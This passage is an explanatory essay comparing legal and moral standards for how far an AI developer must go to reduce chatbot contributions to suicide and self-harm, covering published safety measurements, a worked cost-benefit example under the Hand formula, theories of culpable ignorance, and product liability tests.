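# How far an AI developer must go to reduce a known harm: legal and moral standards compared

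## The question, and the chatbot harms used to test it

When an artificial intelligence (AI) developer learns that its system contributes to a serious harm, both the law and ordinary morality expect the developer to reduce that harm. How far it must go is much less settled, because a developer can usually make the harm rarer but cannot end it without withdrawing the product. Makers of cars and medicines have faced the same problem for generations. In AI, the most pressing case so far is suicide and self-harm among people who talk to chatbots, which many people now use for emotional support as well as for homework and office work.

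A *known harm* is a kind of harm that the developer knows its product contributes to, even if it cannot say which user will suffer it. *Mitigation* is any step that makes such a harm less likely or less severe, from retraining the model behind the chatbot to withdrawing the chatbot. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the mitigations in place.

A company can comply fully with a duty not to falsify its accounts, but a duty to reduce a risk has no such end point, because after every step some risk remains and a further step would remove part of it. The further steps also tend to cost more and achieve less, because a sensible developer takes the cheap and effective ones first. Only withdrawing the product ends the sequence, and withdrawal has drawbacks for users too. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports a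 UK survey from late 2025 for the charity Mental Health UK. Among people who had used chatbots to support their mental health, 66% found them beneficial and 20% said that a chatbot had helped them avoid a potential crisis. But 11% reported receiving harmful information about suicide, and 9% said that a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. These self-reports suggest that taking chatbots away would help some users and hurt others, though they cannot establish what would have happened without them.

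The same difficulty arises within a single mitigation. Chatbots now routinely refer a user who mentions suicide to a crisis line or to another person, but the user may decline. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens next in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, using 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. All 17 made the referral at the start. The simulated user then refused each referral, up to ten times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped mentioning outside help after the first refusal, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was still recommending it after an average of 9.94 refusals.

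Neither extreme of persistence looks right. Nepal and colleagues find it hard to justify giving up after one refusal, but the most persistent chatbots mostly repeated themselves, and Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies once the conversation had changed subject. In all five product lines they tested in two versions, the newer version persisted less. This could be a step backwards, but that depends on how much persistence is right, which they leave open.

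### Conduct, liability and blame

Whether a developer did enough can be a question about a *standard of conduct* (a rule for what someone must do), *liability* (a legal duty to pay or be penalised for a harm), or *blame* (the judgement that someone deserves criticism for what they did). The answers can differ. In many legal systems, a manufacturer must pay for an injury caused by a unit that left the factory flawed, however careful the factory was. A developer can also skip an obvious precaution and owe nothing, because the omission happened to hurt nobody or because no claimant can prove that the precaution would have made a difference. Blame also depends on what people knew and why they acted. An engineer who searched honestly for a risk and missed it has a better excuse than one who found it and kept quiet, even if the same product reached users.

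A comparison of law and ethics must set what the law requires a developer to do against what morality requires it to do, and treat payment and blame separately. It is a mistake to conclude that law and ethics disagree because a legal rule about who pays differs from a moral view about what to do.

Even on that basis, law and ethics might differ in two ways. They might reach different verdicts on the same conduct, as when the law lets a developer stop after a given mitigation and a moral theory demands the next one. Or they might reach the same verdict for different reasons. Suppose both require a developer to retrain its chatbot, the law because retraining costs less than the harm it prevents, and ethics because a company may not profit from endangering people who rely on it. If retraining came to cost more than the harm it prevents, the legal reason would no longer apply but the moral one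 would, and the verdicts would differ. Agreement about one case is therefore weak evidence that law and ethics agree in general.

### What OpenAI has measured

The most detailed developer figures come from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Families are suing the company over the chatbot's safety, and so are eight US states, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. By February 2026 it had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The estimate is rough, and OpenAI warned that it might change materially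 as its methods improved. It also counts everyone who showed these signs of danger while using ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them.

The same publication compared the model OpenAI released in August 2025 with an October update that OpenAI prepared with help from more than 170 clinicians. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automated grading scored the October model at 91% compliance with the company's desired behaviour, up from 77% for the August model.

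The 91% figure comes from test conversations that OpenAI picked because they were likely to draw out bad responses, and OpenAI cautioned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The grading also covered several safety conditions, so a response could fall short for reasons other than a missing helpline. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) therefore misreports the result as ChatGPT failing to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. For the same reasons, one cannot multiply 9% by 1.2 million and conclude that ChatGPT fails more than 100,000 times a week.

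The score depends heavily on the choice of questions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for the same two models on two other sets of self-harm tests, also built around cases that earlier models handled badly. The score rose from 87.4% to 93.3% on one set and from 80.5% to 89.0% on the other. All three sets point to an improvement, but none measures how many bad responses real users receive.

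OpenAI estimated that the rate of responses that did not fully comply with its rules on suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in ordinary use, but it did not publish the starting rate. A 65% cut would leave 3.5% if the starting rate was 10%, and 0.35% if it was 1%. More than a million people are at risk each week. Even if each received only one response that mattered, there would be more than 35,000 poor responses a week at the higher remaining rate and more than 3,500 at the lower one.

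A perfect score would not settle the matter either, because experts disagree about what a good response is. The clinicians working with OpenAI agreed 71 to 77% of the time when they rated the same responses as desirable or undesirable. Part of the disagreement concerns timing. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), a study of a system for detecting danger over the course of a conversation, annotators placed the start of the risk at the same point in 61.3% of the conversations that at least two of them had flagged. The system's verdicts matched the annotators' almost perfectly on whether a conversation contained any risk, but less closely on when the risk began. This suggests that it is easier to agree on whether danger is present than on when a chatbot should respond to it.

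Developers must also trade off missed cases against false alarms. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in every million, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector correctly classifies 99% of messages with such signs and 99% of those without. In a million messages, it would catch 495 of the 500 and miss five. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 999,500, or nearly 10,000 messages, which is about twenty false alarms for every true one. The developer could make the detector more sensitive to catch some of the five missed messages, but this would cause many more false alarms.

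False alarms also do some harm. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with a mental health chatbot, notes that some users talk about suicide as something in their past, or without being in acute danger. The chatbot might be right to continue such a conversation, but a separate detector could interrupt it with a standard crisis message.

### The mitigations of 2026

OpenAI introduced several further mitigations during 2026, starting with age prediction. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day when the person is active and the age they gave. Accounts that seem to belong to minors get a restricted version of ChatGPT, with less exposure to depictions of self-harm and to romantic role play, among other things. The system also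 applies the restrictions when it is unsure, and an adult can lift them by sending a selfie to an identity-checking service. OpenAI gave no accuracy figure. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had been given the teenage version and saw the age check as an invasion of privacy.

In August OpenAI made the restricted version a separate product. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) describes break reminders, alerts to parents who have linked their account to their child's, and a rule that the chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence. OpenAI also argues for keeping teenagers on the service, since some have nobody at home who can help with schoolwork.

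For adults, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the Trusted Contact feature in May. A user nominates another adult, who must accept the role. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason for it but includes no transcript. OpenAI aims to complete each review in under an hour. The feature can protect only people who enrolled before the crisis, and OpenAI has not reported any effect on what happens to them.

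The third addition was short notes that OpenAI calls safety summaries. They record earlier signs of danger for a limited time, so that ChatGPT can consider them when a later request seems harmless. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations, and by 39% where the signs were spread over separate conversations. These results also come from the company's own deliberately hard tests, and they are given without baseline rates, so an improvement of 50% could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries, so the summaries seem to have had little effect on quality.

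Outsiders have begun to check the alerts. In August, Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, published *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. It listed unknowns including how many families had linked their accounts, how long alerts took to arrive and how often the system failed to send one. The organisation then ran its own test, in which parent alerts went off twice across 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputed the findings. The count is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the prompts called for an alert, but it is low enough to cast doubt on the assumption that an announced safeguard works.

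### Distress that emerges slowly

OpenAI's tests mostly concern conversations in which the danger is fairly plain. Peart and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested conversations in which it is less plain. They worked with three community mental health support workers to write a 21-message conversation about everyday tasks and five remarks for the user to make during it, such as a mention of poor sleep or lost appetite. None of the remarks amounted to a crisis on its own. The user made all five in the last message in one condition and one at a time in the other. Two of the support workers decided what response each case called for, from gently suggesting support to setting the task aside.

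OpenAI's GPT-5.5 met the support workers' standard in 59% of conversations when the remarks came together and in 3% when they were spread out. Claude Opus 5, the best of the six models, fell from 97% to 87%. The support workers' expectations hardly changed when the remarks were spread out. Their standard was demanding, and GPT-5.5 still made at least a gentle suggestion of support in 71% of the conversations with spread-out remarks.

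OpenAI had estimated in 2025 that its models remained over 95% reliable in long conversations, and both results can be correct. OpenAI's evaluation included conversations in which the user asked for dangerous information, whereas the Oxford scenarios contained passing signs of depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. The Oxford team also ran the models without the consumer products' extra safety layers and memory, so the results do not measure ChatGPT as people use it. They do show that a test can overstate the failure rate in ordinary use if its cases are hard, or miss failures if it leaves out a common way of expressing distress.

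### The worked example

OpenAI's reports measure responses but not how many deaths a mitigation prevents, which is needed to apply most standards of conduct. The following case therefore uses invented numbers, except for the value of $13 million per life, which approximates the figures that US agencies use. A developer has 100 million users and $10 billion in yearly revenue, and expects its chatbot's failures to contribute to 20 deaths a year. It can choose among three measures, each of which adds to the one before.

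| Measure | Cost per year | Deaths prevented per year | Cost per death prevented | Value of lives saved, at $13 million each | Deaths remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0 | n/a | n/a | 20 |
| 1. Retraining and crisis referral | $10 million | 8 | $1.25 million | $104 million | 12 |
| 2. Human review and alerts to a chosen contact | $100 million | 5 more | $20 million | $65 million | 7 |
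| 3. Ending companion chat for under-18s | $500 million | 4 more | $125 million | $52 million | 3 |

Measure 1 resembles OpenAI's update of October 2025, and measure 2 resembles Trusted Contact. Measure 3 goes further than ChatGPT for Teens because it bars everyone under 18 from companion chat, in which the chatbot acts as a friend or partner. Its $500 million cost consists of $400 million in lost revenue for the developer and $100 million in lost value for the excluded users. Three deaths a year remain after all three measures. Before any mitigation, the average user's risk is one in five million a year. A real developer would not know these quantities so exactly, and suicide rarely has a single cause.

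The $13 million is a "value of a statistical life", which economists derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) illustrates it with 100,000 people who would each pay $100 for a reduction in risk that prevents one death among them in a year. Together they would pay $10 million, which is the value of one statistical life in this example. It is not the price of any particular person's life, or what anyone would pay to save a person from certain death.

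Current official figures are slightly higher than $13 million. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the Department of Health and Human Services' central estimate as $14.1 million, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now lists $14.2 million for 2025, up from $13.2 million for 2023. Using either current figure does not materially change the results. Measure 1 is worth far more than it costs across the whole HHS range. Measure 2 breaks even at $20 million a life, so its cost exceeds its benefit at both central estimates and is slightly below its benefit at the top of the HHS range.

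Measure 3 protects minors, whose lives one US agency briefly valued more highly than adults'. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued a life under 18 at $26 million, twice the adult figure, as a check on its main calculations. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, citing thin evidence and a conflict with other agencies' practice (Federal Register 2026). Even at $26 million a life, the four deaths that measure 3 prevents come to $104 million, about a fifth of its cost. At that value, measure 3 passes only if the calculation leaves out the developer's lost revenue, for instance on the view that users would spend the money elsewhere. The cost is then the $100 million that excluded users lose, slightly less than the $104 million benefit.

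## What it means to know of a harm

The developer in the worked example expects its chatbot's failures to contribute to 20 deaths a year. A real developer would have to find out that number, and OpenAI's published figures do not give it.

A developer can know of a harm in one sense and not in another. It may know that its chatbot sometimes contributes to suicides, but not how often. Even if it knows the rate, it may not know who is in danger until it has evidence about a particular person, such as a conversation that a detector flagged and a reviewer read. A developer may also know none of this when it should have found out.

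The rate matters because it determines which precautions are worth their cost. Suppose the developer in the worked example knows only that there are between 2 and 200 deaths a year, and that each measure prevents the same share of them as before. At 2 deaths a year, measure 1 saves lives worth $10.4 million for $10 million, so it barely passes a cost-benefit test, and the other two fail badly. At 200 deaths a year, all three pass, since even measure 3 saves lives worth $520 million for $500 million. Until the developer finds out the rate, it cannot tell whether a cost-benefit standard requires one measure or all three. It also has a motive not to find out, because a high rate would call for measures 2 and 3, which together cost $600 million a year. The developer would bear $500 million of that and the excluded users $100 million.

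### What the law counts as knowledge

Negligence law requires everyone whose conduct may injure others to take reasonable care. The general type of harm must have been foreseeable, but the particular victim and the exact course of events need not have been. If the harm was foreseeable, a claimant can argue that the developer should have taken precautions, but must still show that the developer took too few.

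Claims that a manufacturer failed to warn of a danger often depend on whether the risk was "known or knowable". In California, a risk is knowable if the scientific knowledge generally accepted at the time would have revealed it. An AI company can therefore have a duty to warn of a risk it never noticed, but only if the law treats its chatbot as a product, which remains unsettled.

Lawyers say a company has *constructive knowledge* of a harm it should have known about. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites a 2014 case about a diet drug in which Pennsylvania's highest court treated constructive knowledge the same as actual knowledge. The court held that a company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

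Actual awareness still affects liability. A developer that consciously disregards a known and substantial risk can be liable for punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. A developer that knows a particular user is in danger may also have a duty to act for that person.

### When ignorance is an excuse

A host who serves sugar without knowing that someone has mixed arsenic into it has a good excuse. Alvarez and Littlejohn note in *When Ignorance is No Excuse* that there is little disagreement about such cases, provided that the person is not at fault for their ignorance. People disagree about when someone is at fault for being ignorant.

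A "benighting act", in the philosopher Holly Smith's term, is an act or omission that leaves a person unaware that what they later do is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of a gym employee who throws away the manual unread and later injures someone by pressing the wrong button. A developer might do something similar by cancelling a project meant to monitor its chatbot's effects.

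Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that people are rarely to blame for wrongs they do in ignorance. Their argument starts from the principle that people are to blame for such a wrong only if they are to blame for their ignorance. That requires an earlier failure to inform themselves, and they are to blame for that failure only if they knew at the time that they ought to do better. If they did not know, the same question arises about that ignorance, and so on backwards. Blame therefore requires that the person at some point acted against their own better judgement, which philosophers call *akrasia*. If people rarely do this, most who do wrong in ignorance are blameless.

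Rosen's argument is about blame and does not remove the duty to inquire. Harman (2011) explains in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* that Rosen accepts that people must ask questions, take notes and stop to think, to the extent that a person of ordinary prudence would. This duty is close to the legal standard of reasonable care. On Rosen's view, a developer could breach it and still be blameless.

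Harman also sets out an objection, credited to Alexander Guerrero, that considerably weakens the argument when the harm is known. Suppose a woman spoons white powder into someone's coffee, thinking it as likely to be cyanide as sugar. She does not know that it is cyanide, but she is plainly to blame, however she came to be unsure. A blameless belief that the powder was sugar might have excused her. A developer that knows its chatbot contributes to some deaths, but not how many, is in a position similar to hers.

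A developer may sincerely believe its chatbot is harmless. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, discusses a comparable case, a ruthless businessman called Potter who thinks his conduct is acceptable. FitzPatrick considers Potter culpable, even if he never acted against his own judgement, because he could reasonably have been expected to learn better. He had the ability and the opportunity to do so, but failed through vices such as arrogance and laziness. FitzPatrick adds that Potter would never have relied on a single group of analysts with vested interests when studying the stock market. A similar criticism could apply to a chatbot company that tests every change for its effect on user retention but never examines the effect on users' mental health.

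According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neil Levy objects that it is unreasonable to expect people to correct a view they see no reason to doubt. This objection has some force for an individual but less for a company, which can pay people to look for problems its managers do not suspect.

Wieland's *Ethics of ignorance* (2020) describes the two main camps on when people are to blame for their ignorance. *Volitionists* such as Rosen blame them only if they were aware that they had to inform themselves better. *Attributionists* blame them whenever the ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern.

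Both camps can condemn someone who chooses ignorance in order to have an excuse, and the criminal law condemns them too. Sarch (2019), in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant*, imagines a car company's chief executive who suspects that his managers are faking emissions tests. He turns down an internal investigation and tells his advisers never to raise the subject again. If prosecutors charged him with aiding the fraud, a court could treat him as if he had known of it, on the grounds of *wilful blindness*, or wilful ignorance. In Global-Tech v. SEB, a 2011 patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Sarch would accept a weaker suspicion, of perhaps 30 or 40%. He also argues that a corporation can count as knowing a fact when its employees culpably keep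 others in the company from learning it.

The doctrine of wilful blindness applies only to people who already suspect something. *Review of Criminally Ignorant* explains that, on Sarch's account, this suspicion creates the duty to find out more. A developer that never suspected a harm might be negligent, but it would not be wilfully blind.

### The argument for a fiduciary duty to investigate

There may be no grounds to suspect some harms until someone examines many conversations together. In the philosophy paper *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (August 2026) argues that developers have a duty to look for such harms. A *fiduciary* must act in another person's interests because that person relies on the fiduciary's judgement, as a trustee must for a trust's beneficiary.

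Lange argues that developers control things that matter greatly to users, and that users cannot protect themselves against developers' choices and come to rely on developers over months of use. A fiduciary relationship also requires the developer to have undertaken to act for the user, since employers have great power over their employees' interests without being fiduciaries. Lange finds this undertaking in the product's design, because an assistant built for advice or companionship expresses concern for the user and invites reliance. He adds that fiduciary law typically enforces such undertakings even when the contract disclaims them.

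A fiduciary's duty of care includes a duty to acquire the knowledge that good judgement requires. Lange applies this to users who gradually become delusional or dependent on a chatbot. The user sees one exchange at a time and may notice nothing, while the developer could detect the pattern across its whole user base. On Lange's view, a developer that could detect such a pattern but fails to do so breaches its duty, even if it could not have prevented the harm. The duty requires only reasonable monitoring, but Lange holds that the developer should not decide alone what is reasonable. Reviewers with no commercial ties to the company should examine its data and cost estimates, and be free to publish their findings.

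The comparison with professionals is open to question, first because a doctor knowingly accepts a patient, whereas Lange infers the developer's undertaking from how its product behaves. The inference is fairly convincing for a companion app that presents itself as a caring friend. It is less convincing for a general assistant used for spreadsheets, although Lange would include such an assistant once a user has relied on it for months and given it a lot of personal context.

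Doctors also mostly investigate the patient in front of them. Drug manufacturers and regulators search whole populations for side effects, and manufacturers must do so even though they are not their customers' fiduciaries. This suggests that a duty to look for harms in aggregate data may not need a fiduciary basis, since ordinary reasonable care could support it. The fiduciary argument adds that failing to look wrongs the user even if no injury follows.

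Not all professionals have to inquire, either. According to City Ethics's summary of work by the legal scholar Rebecca Roiphe, American lawyers may not assist conduct they know to be criminal, but the professional rules define knowledge as actual knowledge. Roiphe concludes that a lawyer may choose not to read documents that might reveal a client's misconduct. This counts against a general professional duty to inquire, but it gives developers little justification for not inquiring. The lawyer's ignorance can protect the client, to whom the lawyer owes loyalty, whereas a developer that avoids learning about harm to its users protects itself.

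Lina Khan and David Pozen object to treating technology companies in general as fiduciaries. They argue that such companies have a built-in conflict of interest, that the duties would be hard to enforce at scale, and that the label could displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the argument to long-term use of AI assistants and by offering it as a guide to how companies should organise themselves, alongside regulation. The argument therefore concerns what developers ought to do, and does not show that a court would order it. Lange also concedes that monitoring gives the developer more power over users, because it requires observing them more closely.

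### How liability can discourage investigation

Whatever its basis, a duty to investigate may conflict with a company's legal interests. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, argues that the prospect of being sued discourages developers from looking for risks and disclosing them. The argument has five premises:

1. Companies already have commercial reasons not to investigate, because the results could hurt their reputation or attract scrutiny.
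2. Lawsuits add to these reasons. Test results can help a claimant prove that the product caused an injury, and they show that the company knew of the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages.
3. Testing also helps the company in court, as evidence of reasonable care, but the added exposure may outweigh this benefit.
4. Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods test partly because regulators can investigate and penalise them. AI developers have no comparable regulator.
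5. It would be unwise to assume that AI developers are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

Liability will therefore tend to make developers investigate and disclose less. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying in AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies.

The argument depends heavily on its third premise, which is based on experience with toxic substances and other dangerous products rather than on data about AI companies. OpenAI's conduct fits the premise only in part. The family of Adam Raine sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the teenager's death. In its response, OpenAI cited its safety testing as evidence that it had taken reasonable steps. While lawsuits were under way, it also published an estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. But it has reported several improvements as percentages without giving the starting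 rates, which a claimant would most want to know. Fear of litigation could explain that omission, but so could uncertainty about the measurements or a wish for good publicity.

The fourth premise needs qualifying because California and New York now require developers of the most powerful models to adopt safety protocols. But these laws target catastrophes and do little to make a company count suicides among its users.

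Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm without any proof of fault, would remove the incentive to stay ignorant, even though ignorance would no longer help a developer look careful. Juries would still tend to award more against a company that knew of the danger, and evidence of causation would become more damaging because the claimant would need to prove little else. He compares a developer that runs a model on its own servers, where it can log how people use it, with one that releases its model for anyone to download. If someone misuses the downloaded model, the victims may be unable to prove which model was involved. A negligence rule at least lets a court counter this advantage by treating the riskier release as careless, which strict liability does not.

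If the argument holds, the threat of legal liability gives a developer a reason not to investigate, even though it has a duty under both negligence law and ordinary morality to investigate as a reasonable company would.

Constructive knowledge is a partial answer. If a court attributes to the developer whatever a reasonable investigation would have shown, ignorance is no defence to a claim for compensation. But the claimant must prove what the investigation would have shown, which is difficult when nobody collected the data. Courts sometimes relax the proof of causation. Ramakrishnan cites a ruling that if an act is negligent because it makes a type of accident more likely, and that type of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Punitive damages are harder to win on the basis of constructive knowledge because they generally depend on what the developer actually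 knew. Wilful blindness covers some of the remaining cases, but Sarch (2017), in *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, points out that it misses professionals who recklessly let their ignorance continue without consciously trying to preserve it.

Legislatures could also penalize developers for failing to investigate. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that injures someone and either failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm or did not employ independent investigators. But these damages would apply only after a successful lawsuit, and missing evidence makes success less likely. Ramakrishnan doubts that they would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks and must empower independent parties to check that they do. The results of mandatory tests could still be used in court, but developers could not avoid producing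 them by choosing not to test.

### Two developers that keep no logs

Suppose two developers run identical chatbots and delete every conversation as soon as it ends. One does this to protect users' privacy, the other because its lawyers have warned that logs could reveal how often the chatbot fails people in danger. Both know from OpenAI's figures that this kind of harm occurs.

Lange argues that a developer legitimately limits how much it must monitor if it designs a system to protect privacy, but evades the duty if its reason for the design is to keep itself from knowing. Hellman (2009), in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason*, proposes a slightly different test, under which deliberate ignorance is culpable only when the decision to remain ignorant is unjustified. She developed it partly to explain why lawyers and doctors may sometimes avoid finding out whether a client or patient is telling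 the truth.

The two tests can give different results. A developer might sincerely care about privacy but give it too much weight, by refusing a small loss of privacy that would prevent many deaths. On Hellman's test, its good motive would not be enough. Sarch's basic definition of wilful ignorance might also cover this developer, since it requires a serious suspicion and a deliberate failure to take reasonably available steps to learn more, whatever the motive.

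The motive should matter little to compensation in negligence, because the test is what a reasonably careful developer would have done, and both developers did the same thing. Both can still find out more after deleting logs. They can test their chatbots with scripted conversations, as Nepal and colleagues did with 17 of them, or ask volunteers to share real ones. They could also have software count warning signs during a conversation and store only the totals. These methods would miss some of the slow changes in individual users that concern Lange, so the privacy-minded developer does lose some information. But if it uses none of these methods, it becomes hard to believe that privacy was its only reason for deleting the logs.

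The motive matters more for blame. Volitionists would blame the developer that deleted its logs to avoid knowing, because it was aware that it ought to find out. Attributionists would blame it for caring too little about its users. Volitionists would excuse the privacy-minded developer if it believed it had done enough. Attributionists would probably excuse it too, unless it was also indifferent to the deaths.

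It may be hard to tell a developer that deletes logs to protect privacy from one that deletes them to avoid knowing of a harm. Lange relies on documented reasons that outsiders can review, but a company that deletes logs on legal advice is unlikely to write down that it wanted to avoid knowing. A rule that required both developers to run the same tests and report the results to an independent body would not depend on their motives. If the rule accepted scripted tests and anonymous totals, the first developer could comply without keeping any conversations, and the second would learn much of what it was trying to avoid knowing.

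## What courts ask: reasonable care and defective design

Once a developer knows roughly how often its chatbot contributes to deaths, American courts have two main ways to judge whether it did enough to prevent them. They examine the developer's conduct under negligence law and the product itself under product liability law. Under product liability law, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if its engineers were careful. Families suing over chatbot deaths usually bring both kinds of claim, partly because courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product.

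### Negligence and the Hand formula

To win in negligence, a claimant must establish duty, breach, causation and damage. The duty is to take reasonable care, and a company breaches it by taking less care than a reasonable company would. Whether a company must also warn outsiders about a dangerous user is a separate and harder question. To establish causation, the claimant must show that the harm would probably not have happened without the breach and was not too remote a consequence of it. Defendants often dispute causation after a suicide. Damage means a kind of injury the law compensates. Death and physical injury qualify, but courts restrict claims for purely emotional or financial harm.

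The amount of mitigation matters mainly at the second step, breach. The best-known account of breach comes from United States v. Carroll Towing, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with a cargo of government flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and the court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault for leaving nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the answer depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was at fault if

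B < P × L

Hand concluded that in a crowded wartime harbour it was fair to require an attendant on board during working hours.

In the worked example, P × L is the number of deaths a measure prevents each year multiplied by $13 million. Measure 1, retraining and crisis referral, costs $10 million and has a P × L of $104 million. Measure 2, human review and alerts, costs $100 million and has a P × L of $65 million. Measure 3, ending companion chat for under-18s, costs $500 million and has a P × L of $52 million. On these figures, the developer must take only measure 1 to avoid being negligent, because it is the only measure that costs less than its P × L. The chatbot will still contribute to 12 deaths a year if the developer takes measure 1 alone.

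The formula has to be applied one measure at a time. Measures 1 and 2 together cost $110 million and save lives worth $169 million, so they would pass as a package. But measure 1 alone costs $10 million and provides $104 million of that benefit. Adding measure 2 costs another $100 million and saves lives worth only $65 million more, so it would fail.

The result for measure 2 also depends on which harms a court counts, and the example includes only deaths. If human review also prevented more than $35 million a year of non-fatal self-harm, the developer would have to introduce it. The result for measure 3 is harder to change, because the loss to excluded users alone exceeds the value of the lives saved.

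Courts rarely do this arithmetic. Judges usually tell jurors to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers that summarises American case law in volumes called Restatements, lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the main factors, but does not require anyone to multiply them. Lawyers can therefore use the Hand formula to structure an argument about breach, but it does not determine the verdict. A jury told that Measure 2 costs one dollar per user per year might well decide that a reasonable company would pay for it.

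### Why industry custom is no defence

A developer might argue that it did as much as its competitors. Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar argument in The T.J. Hooper, a 1932 case about two tugs that lost their coal barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their masters missed forecasts that would have sent them into port. Few tug operators supplied radios at the time. Hand still held the tugs' owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device and that courts must decide for themselves what care requires. The case concerned whether the tugs were seaworthy, but lawyers now cite it for the general rule that custom is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the matter.

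Custom can help either side. All 17 chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested referred a suicidal user to outside help at the start of the conversation, so a developer whose chatbot did not would struggle to explain why. A competitor's better performance can also show that a precaution is feasible. A claimant could point out that Claude Opus 5 did far better than GPT-5.5 in the Oxford tests of slowly emerging distress. OpenAI could reply that those tests left out ChatGPT's other safeguards. If every chatbot had done as badly as GPT-5.5, a court could still find them all inadequate under The T.J. Hooper.

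### Defective design

Strict product liability is easiest to apply when a single unit differs from the maker's specification. When the complaint is about the design, every unit has the alleged defect, so a court must judge the product by something other than the specification. American courts mostly use two tests.

Under the *consumer-expectations test*, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the *risk-utility test*, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, taking into account what a safer design would cost. The Third Restatement's volume on product liability (1998) largely adopts the risk-utility test and generally requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

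In the worked example, the Third Restatement leads to much the same result as the Hand formula. A chatbot without measure 1 is defective, because adding the measure costs far less than the harm it avoids. Once the developer has adopted measure 1, a claimant would have to propose measure 2 or 3 as the alternative design, and each costs more than it saves. In states that follow the Third Restatement, design claims therefore set roughly the same standard of conduct as negligence claims, even though lawyers call the liability strict.

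California, where OpenAI is based and most of the families have sued, is more favourable to claimants. In Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), a case about a worker hurt while operating a loader on sloping ground, the state's Supreme Court allowed claimants to use either test. It also held that under the risk-utility test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the burden shifts to the maker to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court reasoned that the maker has most of the technical evidence.

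The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows how well a precaution works. Suppose that estimates of the deaths measure 2 would prevent range from 3 to 10 a year. The measure would cost $100 million, and the lives saved would be worth between $39 million and $130 million. A claimant who had to prove that the measure was worth its cost might well fail, but so might a developer that had to prove it was not. Uncertainty therefore helps the developer in a negligence claim and the claimant under Barker. Barker partly offsets the incentive not to investigate, since a California developer without data on its safeguards may be unable to defend its design. A developer could still choose not to collect the data if it expected the results to hurt its case.

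The consumer-expectations test does not weigh costs, so a design that passes the Hand formula could still fail it. In Soule v. General Motors (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the test to cases in which jurors can judge from everyday experience how safely a product should perform. Jurors may feel able to say what a family expects when a teenager tells a homework assistant about suicidal thoughts, but everyday experience gives them no basis for deciding how often a detector should be allowed to miss an ambiguous remark. A court would probably apply the risk-utility test to that dispute.

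### The duty to warn

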